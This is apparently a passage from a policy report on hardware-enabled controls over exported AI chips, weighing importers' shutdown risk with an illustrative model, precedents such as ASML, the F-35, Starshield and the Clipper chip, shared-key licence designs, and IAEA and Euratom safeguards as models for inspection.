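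The difference between an embargo and a shutdown is greatest in a short dispute. If a country runs 100,000 chips and replaces a fifth of them each year, a six-week embargo would leave it about 2,300 chips short, and it could catch up once sales resumed. A six-week shutdown would disable all 100,000 chips. Even after a year-long embargo, the country would still have 80,000 working chips, and it would have had a year to negotiate or look for other suppliers. A country that has only begun to build is still waiting for most of the chips it is counting on, so an embargo could hurt it almost as much as a shutdown.

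Some proposals that start from location checks would still put a country's installed chips at risk. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests requiring new chips to prove their location securely before they will work. A verifier could then switch off a country's chips by rejecting their replies. The paper also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases and offering them remote access instead, which would leave those buyers with no chips of their own.

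Ansari cites an estimate that hardware of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have it. One design, from the American research institute RAND, would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expired.

### An illustrative model of the importer's choice

A simple model shows how an importing state might weigh the risk. All the figures in it are invented. Let:

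- *V* be the yearly gain from using foreign chips instead of the best alternative
- *S* be the yearly cost of what the importer has to disclose, such as the location and activity of its chips
- *L* be the loss from one shutdown
- *p* be the chance of a shutdown in any year

The importer's average yearly gain is *V* − *S* − *pL*. It should accept the chips if that is above zero, which means:

*p* < (*V* − *S*) ÷ *L*

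For a country with no good alternative, *V* might be $2 billion, *S* $0.2 billion and *L* $9 billion. The limit is then 1.8 ÷ 9, so the country should accept the chips if it thinks the yearly chance of a shutdown is below 20 per cent. If it had a good second supplier, the foreign chips would be worth less to it and a shutdown would do less damage. With *V* at $0.5 billion, *L* at $3 billion and *S* unchanged, the limit would be 0.3 ÷ 3, or 10 per cent.

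The country with a second supplier tolerates less risk, even though it has less to lose, because that supplier cuts the damage from a shutdown to a third but cuts the net gain to a sixth. This fits how governments have acted, since China, which has Huawei, has been much harder to please than the United Arab Emirates. A dependent country that accepts a foreign-held control may therefore still think the risk is high.

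Disclosure matters more to the country with an alternative. If a better-designed location check halved *S*, the limit would rise from 10 to about 13 per cent for that country, but only from 20 to 21 per cent for the dependent one.

A second supplier does not always lower the limit. A country that kept some Huawei chips mainly as a reserve might lose little of the gain from Nvidia's chips and greatly reduce the damage from a shutdown. With *V* at $1 billion and *L* at $3 billion, the limit would be 27 per cent.

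The model leaves out the most likely use of the control, which is to threaten. A government that drops a digital tax because it fears a shutdown has given something up even though no chip stopped. The model also treats *p* as fixed, like the chance of a flood, but the holder decides whether to act and has most to gain when the importer is most dependent. Finally, the model uses averages, but a yearly risk of 10 per cent means a 41 per cent chance of at least one shutdown in five years, and a government might reject that for its hospitals or army whatever the average gain.

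Nobody can measure *p*, but the few comparable cases give some idea of when a government uses its control over technology and what happens afterwards.

### Six weeks without chip-design software

Engineers cannot lay out a modern chip by hand, so they use electronic design automation (EDA) software. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence and Germany's Siemens together have more than 70 per cent of China's EDA market, according to a Xinhua figure that Verdict cites.

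In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told all three that they needed licences to do business in China. Siemens's letter was dated 23 May. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and then told its staff in China to halt sales and services. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the restriction as a response to China's slow approval of exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Washington thought the delays broke the spirit of a trade truce the two countries had reached in Geneva.

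At talks in London in June, the United States agreed to lift its restrictions on design software, ethane and jet engines, and China agreed to approve rare-earth exports. On 2 July the Commerce Department withdrew the software restrictions with immediate effect. Ma and Zhong (2025) reported the next day, in *US lifts chip design export curbs on China*, that the companies had resumed sales and support or were about to. Synopsys (2025) announced that it was working to restore access to the restricted products, but did not make clear whether customers had also lost the use of software they already had.

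This is strong evidence that Washington will use control over technology as a bargaining tool. Washington removed the restriction in exchange for metals, although what Chinese engineers might do with the software had not changed. But China had started the exchange by holding back something American factories needed, and it got the software back in under six weeks. Malaysia or Portugal would have much less to bargain with.

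### The machines that ASML can reportedly switch off

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is its largest customer for them. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by TechCentral that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. ASML would reportedly do this through the arrangements it uses to service and update them.

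The report relies on anonymous sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. No one has publicly demonstrated the ability, and there is no public report that ASML has used it.

Taiwan may well welcome this control, since its purpose is to stop an invader from using TSMC's factories. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had hinted that an invasion would leave them "non-operable". A foreign-held control is easier to accept when the holder and the importer fear the same enemy, but it would work just as well if the two fell out.

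EUV machines need so much upkeep that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, so a remote disable mainly lets ASML stop them sooner. AI chips need far less help from their maker and can run for years after a dispute begins, so a remote disable would add much more to the exporting state's power over buyers than it adds to ASML's.

American lawmakers have tried to use this need for upkeep. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would ban exports of an older type of ASML machine to China and the servicing of those already there, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls before the United States acted on its own. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April but had not passed Congress when Silicon Canals reported on it. If it became law, Chinese factories could lose the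 use of machines they own because of a decision by the United States, which neither built nor sold them.

### The F-35 and a switch that nobody has shown to exist

In March 2025, as relations between Europe and the Trump administration worsened, a rumour spread in Europe that the United States could disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to allies. The American office that runs the F-35 programme replied that "there is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Belgium's chief of defence insisted that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence department said a kill switch was not possible (OPB, *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe*, 2025).

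Nobody has publicly produced evidence of a switch. The denials cannot prove that there isn't one, for the same reasons that Nvidia's denials could not satisfy China's internet regulator, but the rumour was based only on distrust.

The United States could impair exported F-35s without a kill switch. In Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025), an expert says the jets depend on American software updates and that delays could leave a whole fleet unable to operate. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* points to technical data that Lockheed Martin, which makes the jet, and Pratt & Whitney, which makes the engine, do not share. Lockheed says it gives customers all the infrastructure and data they need to sustain their aircraft.

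In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, told a radio station that the F-35's software could be "jailbroken", meaning that owners could bypass the maker's locks. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check this. Even if Tuinman is right, jailbreaking the software would not provide spare parts, and the Netherlands has no other fighter aircraft.

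Fear of a cut-off may be losing Lockheed orders. Buckby (2026), in *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets*, reports that Canada agreed to buy 88 F-35s in January 2023 but was committed to only 16 by October 2026. Teige (2026), in *Canada Weighs Gripen*, reports that Canada has accepted its first jets while it reviews the rest, and that the Swedish company Saab has named Canadian partners to help build its Gripen fighter there. Price and the trade war also influence the review, so how much the fear matters is unclear. Buying Gripens would not end Canada's dependence on the United States, because the plane has an American engine.

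National Security Journal argues that European fears have little basis in history, since Turkey is the only ally whose support Washington has cut off in this way, and doing so caused political damage. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 because it had bought Russian air-defence missiles. Turkey's jets were still in the United States, so Washington blocked their delivery rather than disabling aircraft that Turkey was already flying.

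### Starshield: a remote limit on equipment in use

A more recent case is closer to what importers of AI chips fear. Starshield is a military version of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukrainian forces mount Starshield terminals on vehicles and drones. One night in October 2026, without warning, new restrictions limited how fast a terminal could move without losing its connection. Troops had to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*.

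Service soon improved at speeds of up to 160 km/h, but the formal limit stayed in place and Ukrainian officials did not know why SpaceX's network had imposed it. On 16 October, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cited unnamed sources as saying that the order came from inside the White House. By 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry had said that the speed restrictions were gone. They had hampered drones that intercept Russian attack drones, according to *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026). In November, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told European leaders about further restrictions, according to *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access* (Jewett, 2026).

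If the sources are right, the White House remotely limited equipment that a partner was using in a war. That makes Turkey a much less reassuring precedent. But Starshield is a service, like the email account that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost, and its terminals are useless without SpaceX's satellites. A renewable licence would make an AI chip similarly dependent on someone abroad.

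The restriction was also partial. Limiting a terminal's speed is easier to order, and easier to explain away, than cutting off an army's communications. Someone who controlled a country's AI chips could likewise slow them by a third for a few weeks. In the model, a partial limit has a smaller *L* but probably a larger *p*.

### Would a shutdown destroy the exporter's market?

Defenders of chip-level controls can reply that the exporting state could use them as leverage only once, because every buyer in the world would then learn that its own chips could be shut off and would look for another supplier. On this argument, Washington would never use the controls this way, because doing so would ruin one of America's most valuable industries to win one dispute.

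This is partly true. China once provided up to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. The US and Chinese governments have since imposed restrictions, and Huawei now expects its AI chip revenue to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

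But the prospect of losing that market did not stop Washington from restricting sales. The government made the decision, while Nvidia bore most of the cost. An American president in a crisis might again put the dispute ahead of a company's future sales, especially if the company would not lose those sales until years later.

How quickly the losses came would depend on which other suppliers buyers had. AMD and most of Nvidia's other rivals are also American, so a buyer that feared the US government would mainly have to consider Huawei. Epoch AI, a research group, has compared Nvidia's and Huawei's chips and output in 2026, using estimated production and assumed prices.

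| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined processing power, as a number of H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Leading chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Trillions of 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Its best chip has about half the processing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But the two companies offer about the same memory bandwidth for the money, and bandwidth often limits how fast a finished model runs, so a buyer that mainly wanted to run models would lose less by switching than one that wanted to train them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete the training, even with help from Huawei's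 engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Buyers would also struggle to get Huawei's chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt but cannot make enough for China, and that it recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

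Fast memory is the main bottleneck for Chinese AI chip production, and Epoch AI does not expect China to overcome it soon. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, less than Nvidia makes now.

For the next few years, then, the threat of lost customers is weak protection for most importers. Buyers frightened by a shutdown elsewhere would have little choice, so they would probably keep ordering from Nvidia while funding alternatives. Washington could also present the country it had punished as a special case. Canada still agreed to buy F-35s less than four years after the United States expelled Turkey from the programme.

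Disabling chips that a customer had paid for would alarm other buyers more than refusing a sale would, and this may be enough to make shutdowns rare. The risk of alarming buyers does much less to prevent threats, because Washington could make them in private and withdraw them if they failed.

Buying from Huawei would also mean that a Chinese company held the firmware signing key for part of the country's computing. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could breach US export controls. A state that ran both US and Chinese chips would be exposed to two governments, but it would lose all its computing power only if both cut it off at the same time.

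## Arrangements in which importer and exporter share the keys

A state that runs both American and Chinese chips has two foreign governments to worry about. It could instead buy American chips and ask for a share of the keys that control them. To suit both sides, an arrangement of this kind would have to pass four tests:

1. The exporting state can detect diversion.
2. The importing state can inspect the mechanism.
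3. No single state can shut down the installed base, meaning the chips that the importer has already bought and is running.
4. Data about sensitive workloads stays in the importing state.

The US government cares most about the first test, and importers care most about the other three. The table shows how five designs do on these tests, and none passes all four unconditionally.

| Design | Can the exporter detect diversion? | Can the importer inspect it? | Can one state shut down the chips? | Does workload data stay home? |
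|---|---|---|---|---|
| The importer runs the checks and the exporter audits them | Yes, if audits are unannounced | The checking software, but not the chip | No | Yes, apart from what auditors see on site |
| A verifier inside the importing state sends out only a yes or a no | Yes, if the exporter can trust the verifier | The verifier, but not the chip | No, if the answer goes to people and not to the chips | Yes |
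| Chips report but have no disable function | Yes | Only if the vendor opens the firmware | Not until new firmware adds a way | Depends on what they report |
| Firmware updates need both sides' signatures | No, this needs a separate check | Yes, if the importer gets the code before signing | No, if old firmware never expires | Yes, if the importer rejects updates that collect it |
| Several key holders issue renewable licences | Yes, if renewal depends on a location check | With difficulty | Depends on who holds the keys | Yes, if a request identifies only the chip |

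Much of the research on these designs concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A FlexHEG device would put a "guarantee processor" beside an AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would enforce rules that several states had agreed on and prove to each of them that it was doing so. Britain, which imports its most advanced AI chips, commissioned a three-part series on the idea through ARIA, a government research agency. The series begins with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

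### Checks that the importer runs

Malaysia could run its own landmark servers, send challenges to the chips in Johor and give the United States the results. If American auditors got the verification keys from Nvidia, Malaysia could not forge the chips' replies, but it could still misreport how long they took. So the auditors would have to repeat some measurements from their own server, at times Malaysia could not predict.

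They could also choose serial numbers at random from the export records and ask to see those chips. They would need as large a sample as inspectors who take chips apart, but they would only have to switch each chip on and ask for its attestation.

The importer would keep almost all the data, but it would have to admit foreign officials at short notice. The nearest existing arrangement is G42's Regulated Technology Environment in the UAE, where a company collects the evidence and no audit results are public.

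### A verifier that sends out only a yes or a no

A verifier inside the importing state could challenge every chip, time the replies, compare the serial numbers with the export records, and send only its conclusion abroad. The exporter would learn whether the chips passed these checks but not how heavily they were used.

The question that the verifier answers has to be worded carefully, because some chips in a large fleet are always out of order. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Meta that imply about one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours that a chip runs. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. If the question was whether every chip had replied today, the answer would almost always be no. If it was whether 99 per cent had replied in the past month,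 a smuggler could take nearly 1,000 chips without changing the answer. The verifier would probably have to name chips that had been silent for several months, which would give the exporter a little more information but still none about workloads.

Both sides also have to trust the verifier's equipment. The exporter may suspect that the importer has rigged it, and the importer may suspect that it secretly sends data abroad. Cankaya and colleagues address the related problem of proving that a data centre has not done undeclared work. They propose a device that does not require either side to trust a processor the other controls. It would sit on the cables between the data centre and the outside world, compute hashes (short fingerprints) of the data passing through, and send only the hashes to the foreign auditor. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, would give the operator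 a copy of everything the auditor received, so the operator could confirm that the device had sent nothing else.

The auditor could later choose some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The operator would send this data to a secure facility, where computers would compare it with the declared work without showing it to the auditor. If the operator had misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much data the centre handled.

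This design discloses more than a yes-or-no answer, but it could reveal undeclared computing, which a location check cannot do. It does not count chips, so the exporter would still need a location check to detect diversion. It works only if the building has no hidden cables or radio links, and a suspicious exporter would probably want its own inspectors to confirm that.

Another way to build trust is to use two processors, one made by each of two rival blocs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests this design, with the device locking down if the processors' outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too. But if the device could also stop the AI chip, either bloc could shut the chip down by making its own processor disagree. The design is safer if the device only reports on the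 chip, because the importer's chips would then keep running after a disagreement, although the exporter would get no report.

### Reports without a switch, and updates with two signatures

Chips could report to the exporter without giving it a way to disable them. Aarne and Petrie describe international agreements that work this way. The devices would prove that a state was keeping to the rules. If the state broke the rules or stopped reporting, the other states would retaliate by means other than disabling its devices. An operator would always know what its devices were reporting and could refuse to report it. In the chip trade, the exporter's obvious retaliation would be to stop selling chips to that state.

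The weakness for the exporter is that a smuggled chip keeps working after it stops reporting. Aarne and Petrie also point out that a government could claim to have lost some chips and put them in a secret data centre. An exporter who relied on reports could punish the country but could not disable the missing chips.

The importer still has to worry that new firmware could add a disable function, unless updates need the importing state's signature as well as the vendor's. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a more general version, in which a device accepts an update only if enough of a preselected set of parties have authorised it. Different kinds of update could need approval from different parties. For example, the importing state might have to approve any change to what a chip reports, but let the vendor fix a faulty fan controller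 on its own.

If the importer and the vendor disagree about an update, the chip keeps running the old firmware. Each side can therefore block changes, but neither can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If the importer rejects a security fix, however, the exporter may suspect it of doing so to keep a flaw that helps smugglers.

The protection from joint signing disappears if firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each version might last three months, so that every state has to adopt the current rules. If the parties could not agree on the next version, all the devices would lock down. Each update would then work like a licence renewal that any party could block by refusing to sign.

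Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let one party, or a majority, extend the life of the current firmware version. If the importing state could do this alone, nobody else could shut down its chips. But it could also publicly agree to stricter firmware and secretly extend the old version in some of its data centres. Attestation would reveal this on chips the exporter could reach, but not on chips the importer claimed to have lost. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers every signature, so that a state could not approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

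### Renewable licences from several key holders

Reporting leaves smuggled chips running, a problem that renewable licences address. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests such licences for exports to countries where theft or re-export is likely, since a stolen chip would lose most of its value when its licence ran out.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a chip might request a licence. Thousands of small circuits, spread across the chip, would each generate a number never used before. The owner would probably pass these numbers to the licence issuer, who would use a secret key to produce a licence for each one. Each licence would work only for its own number, so smugglers could not copy one from another chip. A circuit without a recent licence would block a piece of essential logic. According to Ansari, 10,000 of these circuits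 would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Because the circuits would be small and widely spread, they would be hard to remove, but also hard for an importer's inspectors to check.

Several states could share the power to issue licences. The chip could count separate signatures or check a single threshold signature. A 2-of-3 threshold signature can be pictured using a straight line on a graph. The secret key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each of the three holders knows one other point on the line. Any two holders could work out the line, and therefore the key, but one could not, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Each holder can use its point to compute part of a signature without revealing the point to the others, and two parts combine into a signature that the chip can check with one public key.

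If renewal needs *k* of *n* holders, the number who must refuse in order to stop the chips is:

holders needed for a shutdown = *n* − *k* + 1

When that many refuse, only *k* − 1 are left, one too few to renew. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k* as the number of votes needed to block a decision, which is one short.)

| Renewal rule | Who can renew | Who can stop the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
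| 1 of 2 | Either holder | Only both together |
| 2 of 2 | Only both together | Either holder |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three |
| 4 of 5 | Any four | Any two |

If *n* parties hold keys, the number needed to renew a licence and the number needed to stop the chips always add up to *n* + 1. For a given *n*, making a shutdown harder therefore makes it easier to renew licences for smuggled chips.

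A 2-of-2 rule fails the importer's third test. If the United States and Malaysia each held a key, either could shut down every chip in Johor by withholding it. Malaysia would gain little from having the same power, because it would be shutting down its own data centres.

Under a 1-of-2 rule, Malaysia could renew the licences itself, so the United States could not shut down the chips. The rule would still help against a dishonest operator, because an honest government would not renew licences for chips that had disappeared from Johor, but it would not help if the government colluded with the smugglers. Aarne and Petrie suggest a larger version, in which a licence from any one of several major states would be enough, so a shutdown would require all of them to refuse. An importer outside that group would depend on at least one of its members to keep its chips running.

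### Why the third key holder decides

Under a 2-of-3 rule, the United States, Malaysia and a third party could each hold a key. The third party would decide only when the two governments disagreed. It could stop the chips by joining the United States in refusing to renew their licences, or it could join Malaysia in renewing licences that Washington wanted to refuse, including licences for smuggled chips.

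*Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes governing AI agents through signed computing licences, calls whoever holds the signing key "the governance authority". With three keys, who has that authority depends on which holders act together. If Nvidia held the third key, the US government could order it not to sign, so the United States would in effect control two keys and could shut down the chips alone. A close American ally would be more independent than Nvidia, but perhaps not by much in a crisis. If a close ally of Malaysia held the third key, the two countries could renew any licence without US agreement.

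The importer can estimate how much protection a third holder offers. Let *p* be the chance that the exporter tries to shut down the chips in a given year, and *q* the chance that the third holder joins in. If the importer always signs:

yearly chance of a shutdown = *p* × *q*

Suppose *p* is 15 per cent and the importer will accept a risk of up to 10 per cent, the limit in the earlier example of a country with a second supplier. If the third holder is an ally that would follow Washington nine times in ten, the risk is 13.5 per cent and the importer should refuse. The importer should accept if the third holder would follow only one time in three, because the risk is then 5 per cent. These figures are invented, and *q* would not stay fixed, because Washington could also put pressure on the third holder, which would find it hard to say no if it too depended on American chips.

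Adding more key holders does not remove the exporter's power to stop the chips unless the holders decide independently. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the exporter and two loyal allies could stop the chips, just as the exporter alone could under a 2-of-2 rule. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a bloc of *b* holders can cause a shutdown if *b* is at least *n* − *k* + 1, and can renew any licence if *b* is at least *k*. Aarne and Petrie consider a case in which two of three blocs must approve an extension. Two blocs could collude, threaten to let the third's chips lock down, and demand concessions.

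Key holders' alliances matter most at the time of a dispute, which could be years after the sale. Aarne and Petrie expect manufacturers to put the holders' public keys into each device during assembly, so a neutral holder might become one side's ally while the chips were still in use. Threshold signatures help a little, since holders can pass new shares of the key to a new group without changing the public key in the chip. But former holders who kept their old shares could still combine them.

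A holder can also fail to sign because of a cyberattack, a lost key or a change of government, and the chip cannot distinguish this from a deliberate refusal. Longer licences would give the holders more time to recover, and a chip could fall back to a limited set of uses when its licence expired. Aarne and Petrie suggest that small clusters, or models the parties had already approved as safe, could keep running. A hospital might then keep using its diagnostic model during a dispute that stopped a large training run.

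### The Clipper chip: two key holders, one government

The US government tried splitting keys in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which critics compare the Chip Security Act. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report to Congress, each chip had its own secret key, which the government split into two parts. The Commerce Department held one part and the Treasury the other, and investigators with a court order needed both to listen to a telephone call.

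This was a 2-of-2 rule, so either department could block access, which offered some protection against a dishonest official in one of them. But the staff of both departments answered to the president, and the Treasury had a conflict of interest because it could conduct wiretaps itself. For a foreign buyer, the two departments amounted to one key holder, the United States.

Clipper would have failed an importer's other tests too. The encryption algorithm was classified and the chip resisted reverse engineering, so foreign inspectors could not check either. It was designed to give the US government access to the contents of calls, which are far more sensitive than a chip's location. Clipper did not let the government switch a telephone off, so the response to it is evidence of whether people trust split keys but not of how they react to a kill switch.

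There is little direct evidence of how foreign buyers reacted to Clipper. The National Research Council thought it "highly unlikely" that foreign governments would buy Clipper devices for secure communications, but this was a prediction. *International Relations*, an essay on the plan, also expressed doubt that many foreigners would want a product that guaranteed the US government could listen in. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 telephones from a range in which only some models contained the chip. The model that relied on Clipper alone went mainly to US government customers. The chip also found few private buyers in the United States, so foreign distrust cannot fully explain its failure.

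Foreign governments reacted more clearly to key escrow, the wider policy of storing keys where investigators could get them. Jarvis and Martin report in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that France supported the American proposals in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed them on civil liberties grounds. In 1997 the OECD declined to support key escrow. The European Commission rejected it that October because people and companies who feared monitoring might stay offline. These objections concerned surveillance in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how governments viewed American key holders.

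Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved and concluded that the decisive factor was American industry's warning that key escrow would cost it foreign sales. Stewart Baker, the National Security Agency's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told them that "nobody looked too closely" at this claim. He thought the keys for products sold in Turkey, for example, could have stayed there and been subject to Turkish court orders.

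The United States considered a similar arrangement. Draft export rules from November 1995 would have allowed key holders certified by a foreign government that had a suitable agreement with Washington. But for products used in the United States, the FBI wanted no foreign company or government to hold the keys. American officials had the same objection to foreign key holders that importing states have now.

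Baker's idea suits wiretaps better than AI chips. Turkey would want a wiretap system to work because its police have their own reasons to listen to Turkish criminals. But a government that imports AI chips may gain from overlooking their diversion, so the exporter would not want that government to hold the only licence key.

### What engineers have built

Requiring several signatures is not technically difficult. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) tested 2-of-3 and 3-of-3 rules on software packages for robots, using separate signatures rather than a threshold signature. Requiring three signatures instead of one increased each package's signed wrapper from 457 to 1,200 bytes and made checking 1,000 packages take about two and a half times as long. Neither increase would matter for an AI chip whose firmware changes a few times a year. Caliptra, the open design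 for a module that measures firmware, already lets a device's owner sign the module's firmware alongside the vendor. That signature does not cover the rest of the chip, and the owner is usually a company, but the same check could in principle use a government's key.

Attestation and timing exist too, so an importing state could start running its own checks fairly soon if Nvidia cooperated. An in-country verifier that both sides trusted would take longer. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their device, at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

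Shared control over whether chips run remains theoretical. In April 2026 Ansari found no prototype of a system that required several parties to sign before a training run could start. Researchers had proposed dividing the authority to disable chips among several states, but nobody had designed such an arrangement in detail. Open questions included how to manage the keys, how to choose their holders, and what to do when a holder did not respond.

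Petrie and Aarne estimate that building FlexHEG into leading AI chips would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the whole change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer began. Adding the hardware to existing chips would be faster, but the added hardware would be easier to remove.

A licence that only one party controls could arrive much sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a firmware update might be enough to add renewable licences to current chips, and that renewal could depend on a chip reporting its location. Someone with physical access to the chip might be able to bypass such a licence, but most data centres would have no reason to try as long as the renewals kept coming. Nvidia already holds the signing key for that update. An importing state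 could therefore face a licence that only Nvidia or Washington can renew, several years before it can buy a chip that also requires the state's signature.

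## Arrangements run by a regional or international body

A licence that needs several signatures protects an importing state only if the third key holder is willing to disagree with the United States. An agency that belongs to many states might be more willing to do so than a single ally. Such agencies have existed for nuclear energy since the late 1950s. They check that uranium and plutonium from civilian plants are not used in weapons, much as the United States wants to check that AI chips do not go to China.

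The governments that admitted these inspectors had objections like those of today's chip importers. They feared for their industrial secrets, disliked foreign interference in their plants, and resented rules that applied to only some countries.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, check their civilian nuclear material. The model for their agreements with the agency is IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The checks, called safeguards, resemble an audit:

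1. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the IAEA.
2. Inspectors compare the reports with each plant's records, then measure the material themselves.
3. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras watch the places where material could leave.
4. The IAEA calculates how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

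Several rules protect the state's secrets. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and may not pass what it learns to other states. If the state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must study it on the state's premises. On routine visits, they can enter only the parts of a plant that both sides have agreed on, and state officials may accompany them. The IAEA can attach seals or install cameras only where a detailed agreement with the state allows it.

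The state also has a say in who inspects it. The IAEA proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can also object later, and the IAEA then has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the agency's Board of Governors can act. Under such a rule, Malaysia could reject a particular American auditor but would still have to accept audits.

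There is even a limit on how much routine inspection a state can face. For a large plant that handles plutonium, it is:

maximum inspector-days per year = 30 × √(kilograms of plutonium held or processed in a year, whichever is greater)

A nuclear plant that handles 400 kg of material can face up to 600 inspector-days a year, and one that handles four times as much can face only twice as many. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive sites and a week elsewhere, though they can make some visits unannounced. Chip inspectors would need to make more unannounced visits so that nobody could move servers beforehand.

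In 1967 Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons opposed a treaty that required only countries without such weapons to accept safeguards, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. Their nuclear companies would have borne costs that American competitors escaped. The United States responded by offering its own civilian plants for inspection, in an agreement that took effect in 1980. The IAEA has inspected few of them, so the offer was largely symbolic, but it helped make the treaty acceptable. The United States could do the same for chips by subjecting American neoclouds to the location checks from which Nvidia now exempts them.

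An exporting state would have reason to doubt inspectors of this kind. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium at others. The inspectors discovered the programme's scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries have since given inspectors wider access, but an agency that mainly checks declared sites can still miss undeclared ones.

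### Euratom: a regional inspector that the IAEA checks

Six European countries founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and have stronger powers than the IAEA's. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Commission consults a member state once, before an inspector's first assignment there. After that, the inspector can visit at any time and see all the places, data and people the work requires. If anyone blocks an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days, to order it.

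The Commission can also punish companies by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial or technical help, putting them under outside administration for up to four months, or taking away their nuclear material. An appeal suspends the penalty unless the court orders immediate enforcement.

When European states signed the NPT, they did not want the IAEA to displace Euratom's inspection system. They insisted on an agreement that would leave the rights and obligations of Euratom and its members unaffected, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973). Under that agreement, Euratom continues to inspect the plants, and the IAEA checks Euratom's findings, partly with its own measurements. The IAEA must take into account how effective Euratom's system is.

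Having both Euratom and the IAEA carry out inspections was expensive. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards in the European Union*, its inspectors either watched Euratom's at work or joined them in a team. By 1991 the two organisations had concluded that they were duplicating a lot of work, and in 1992 they agreed to divide it better. But without the IAEA's inspections, other countries would have had to trust Europeans to inspect themselves.

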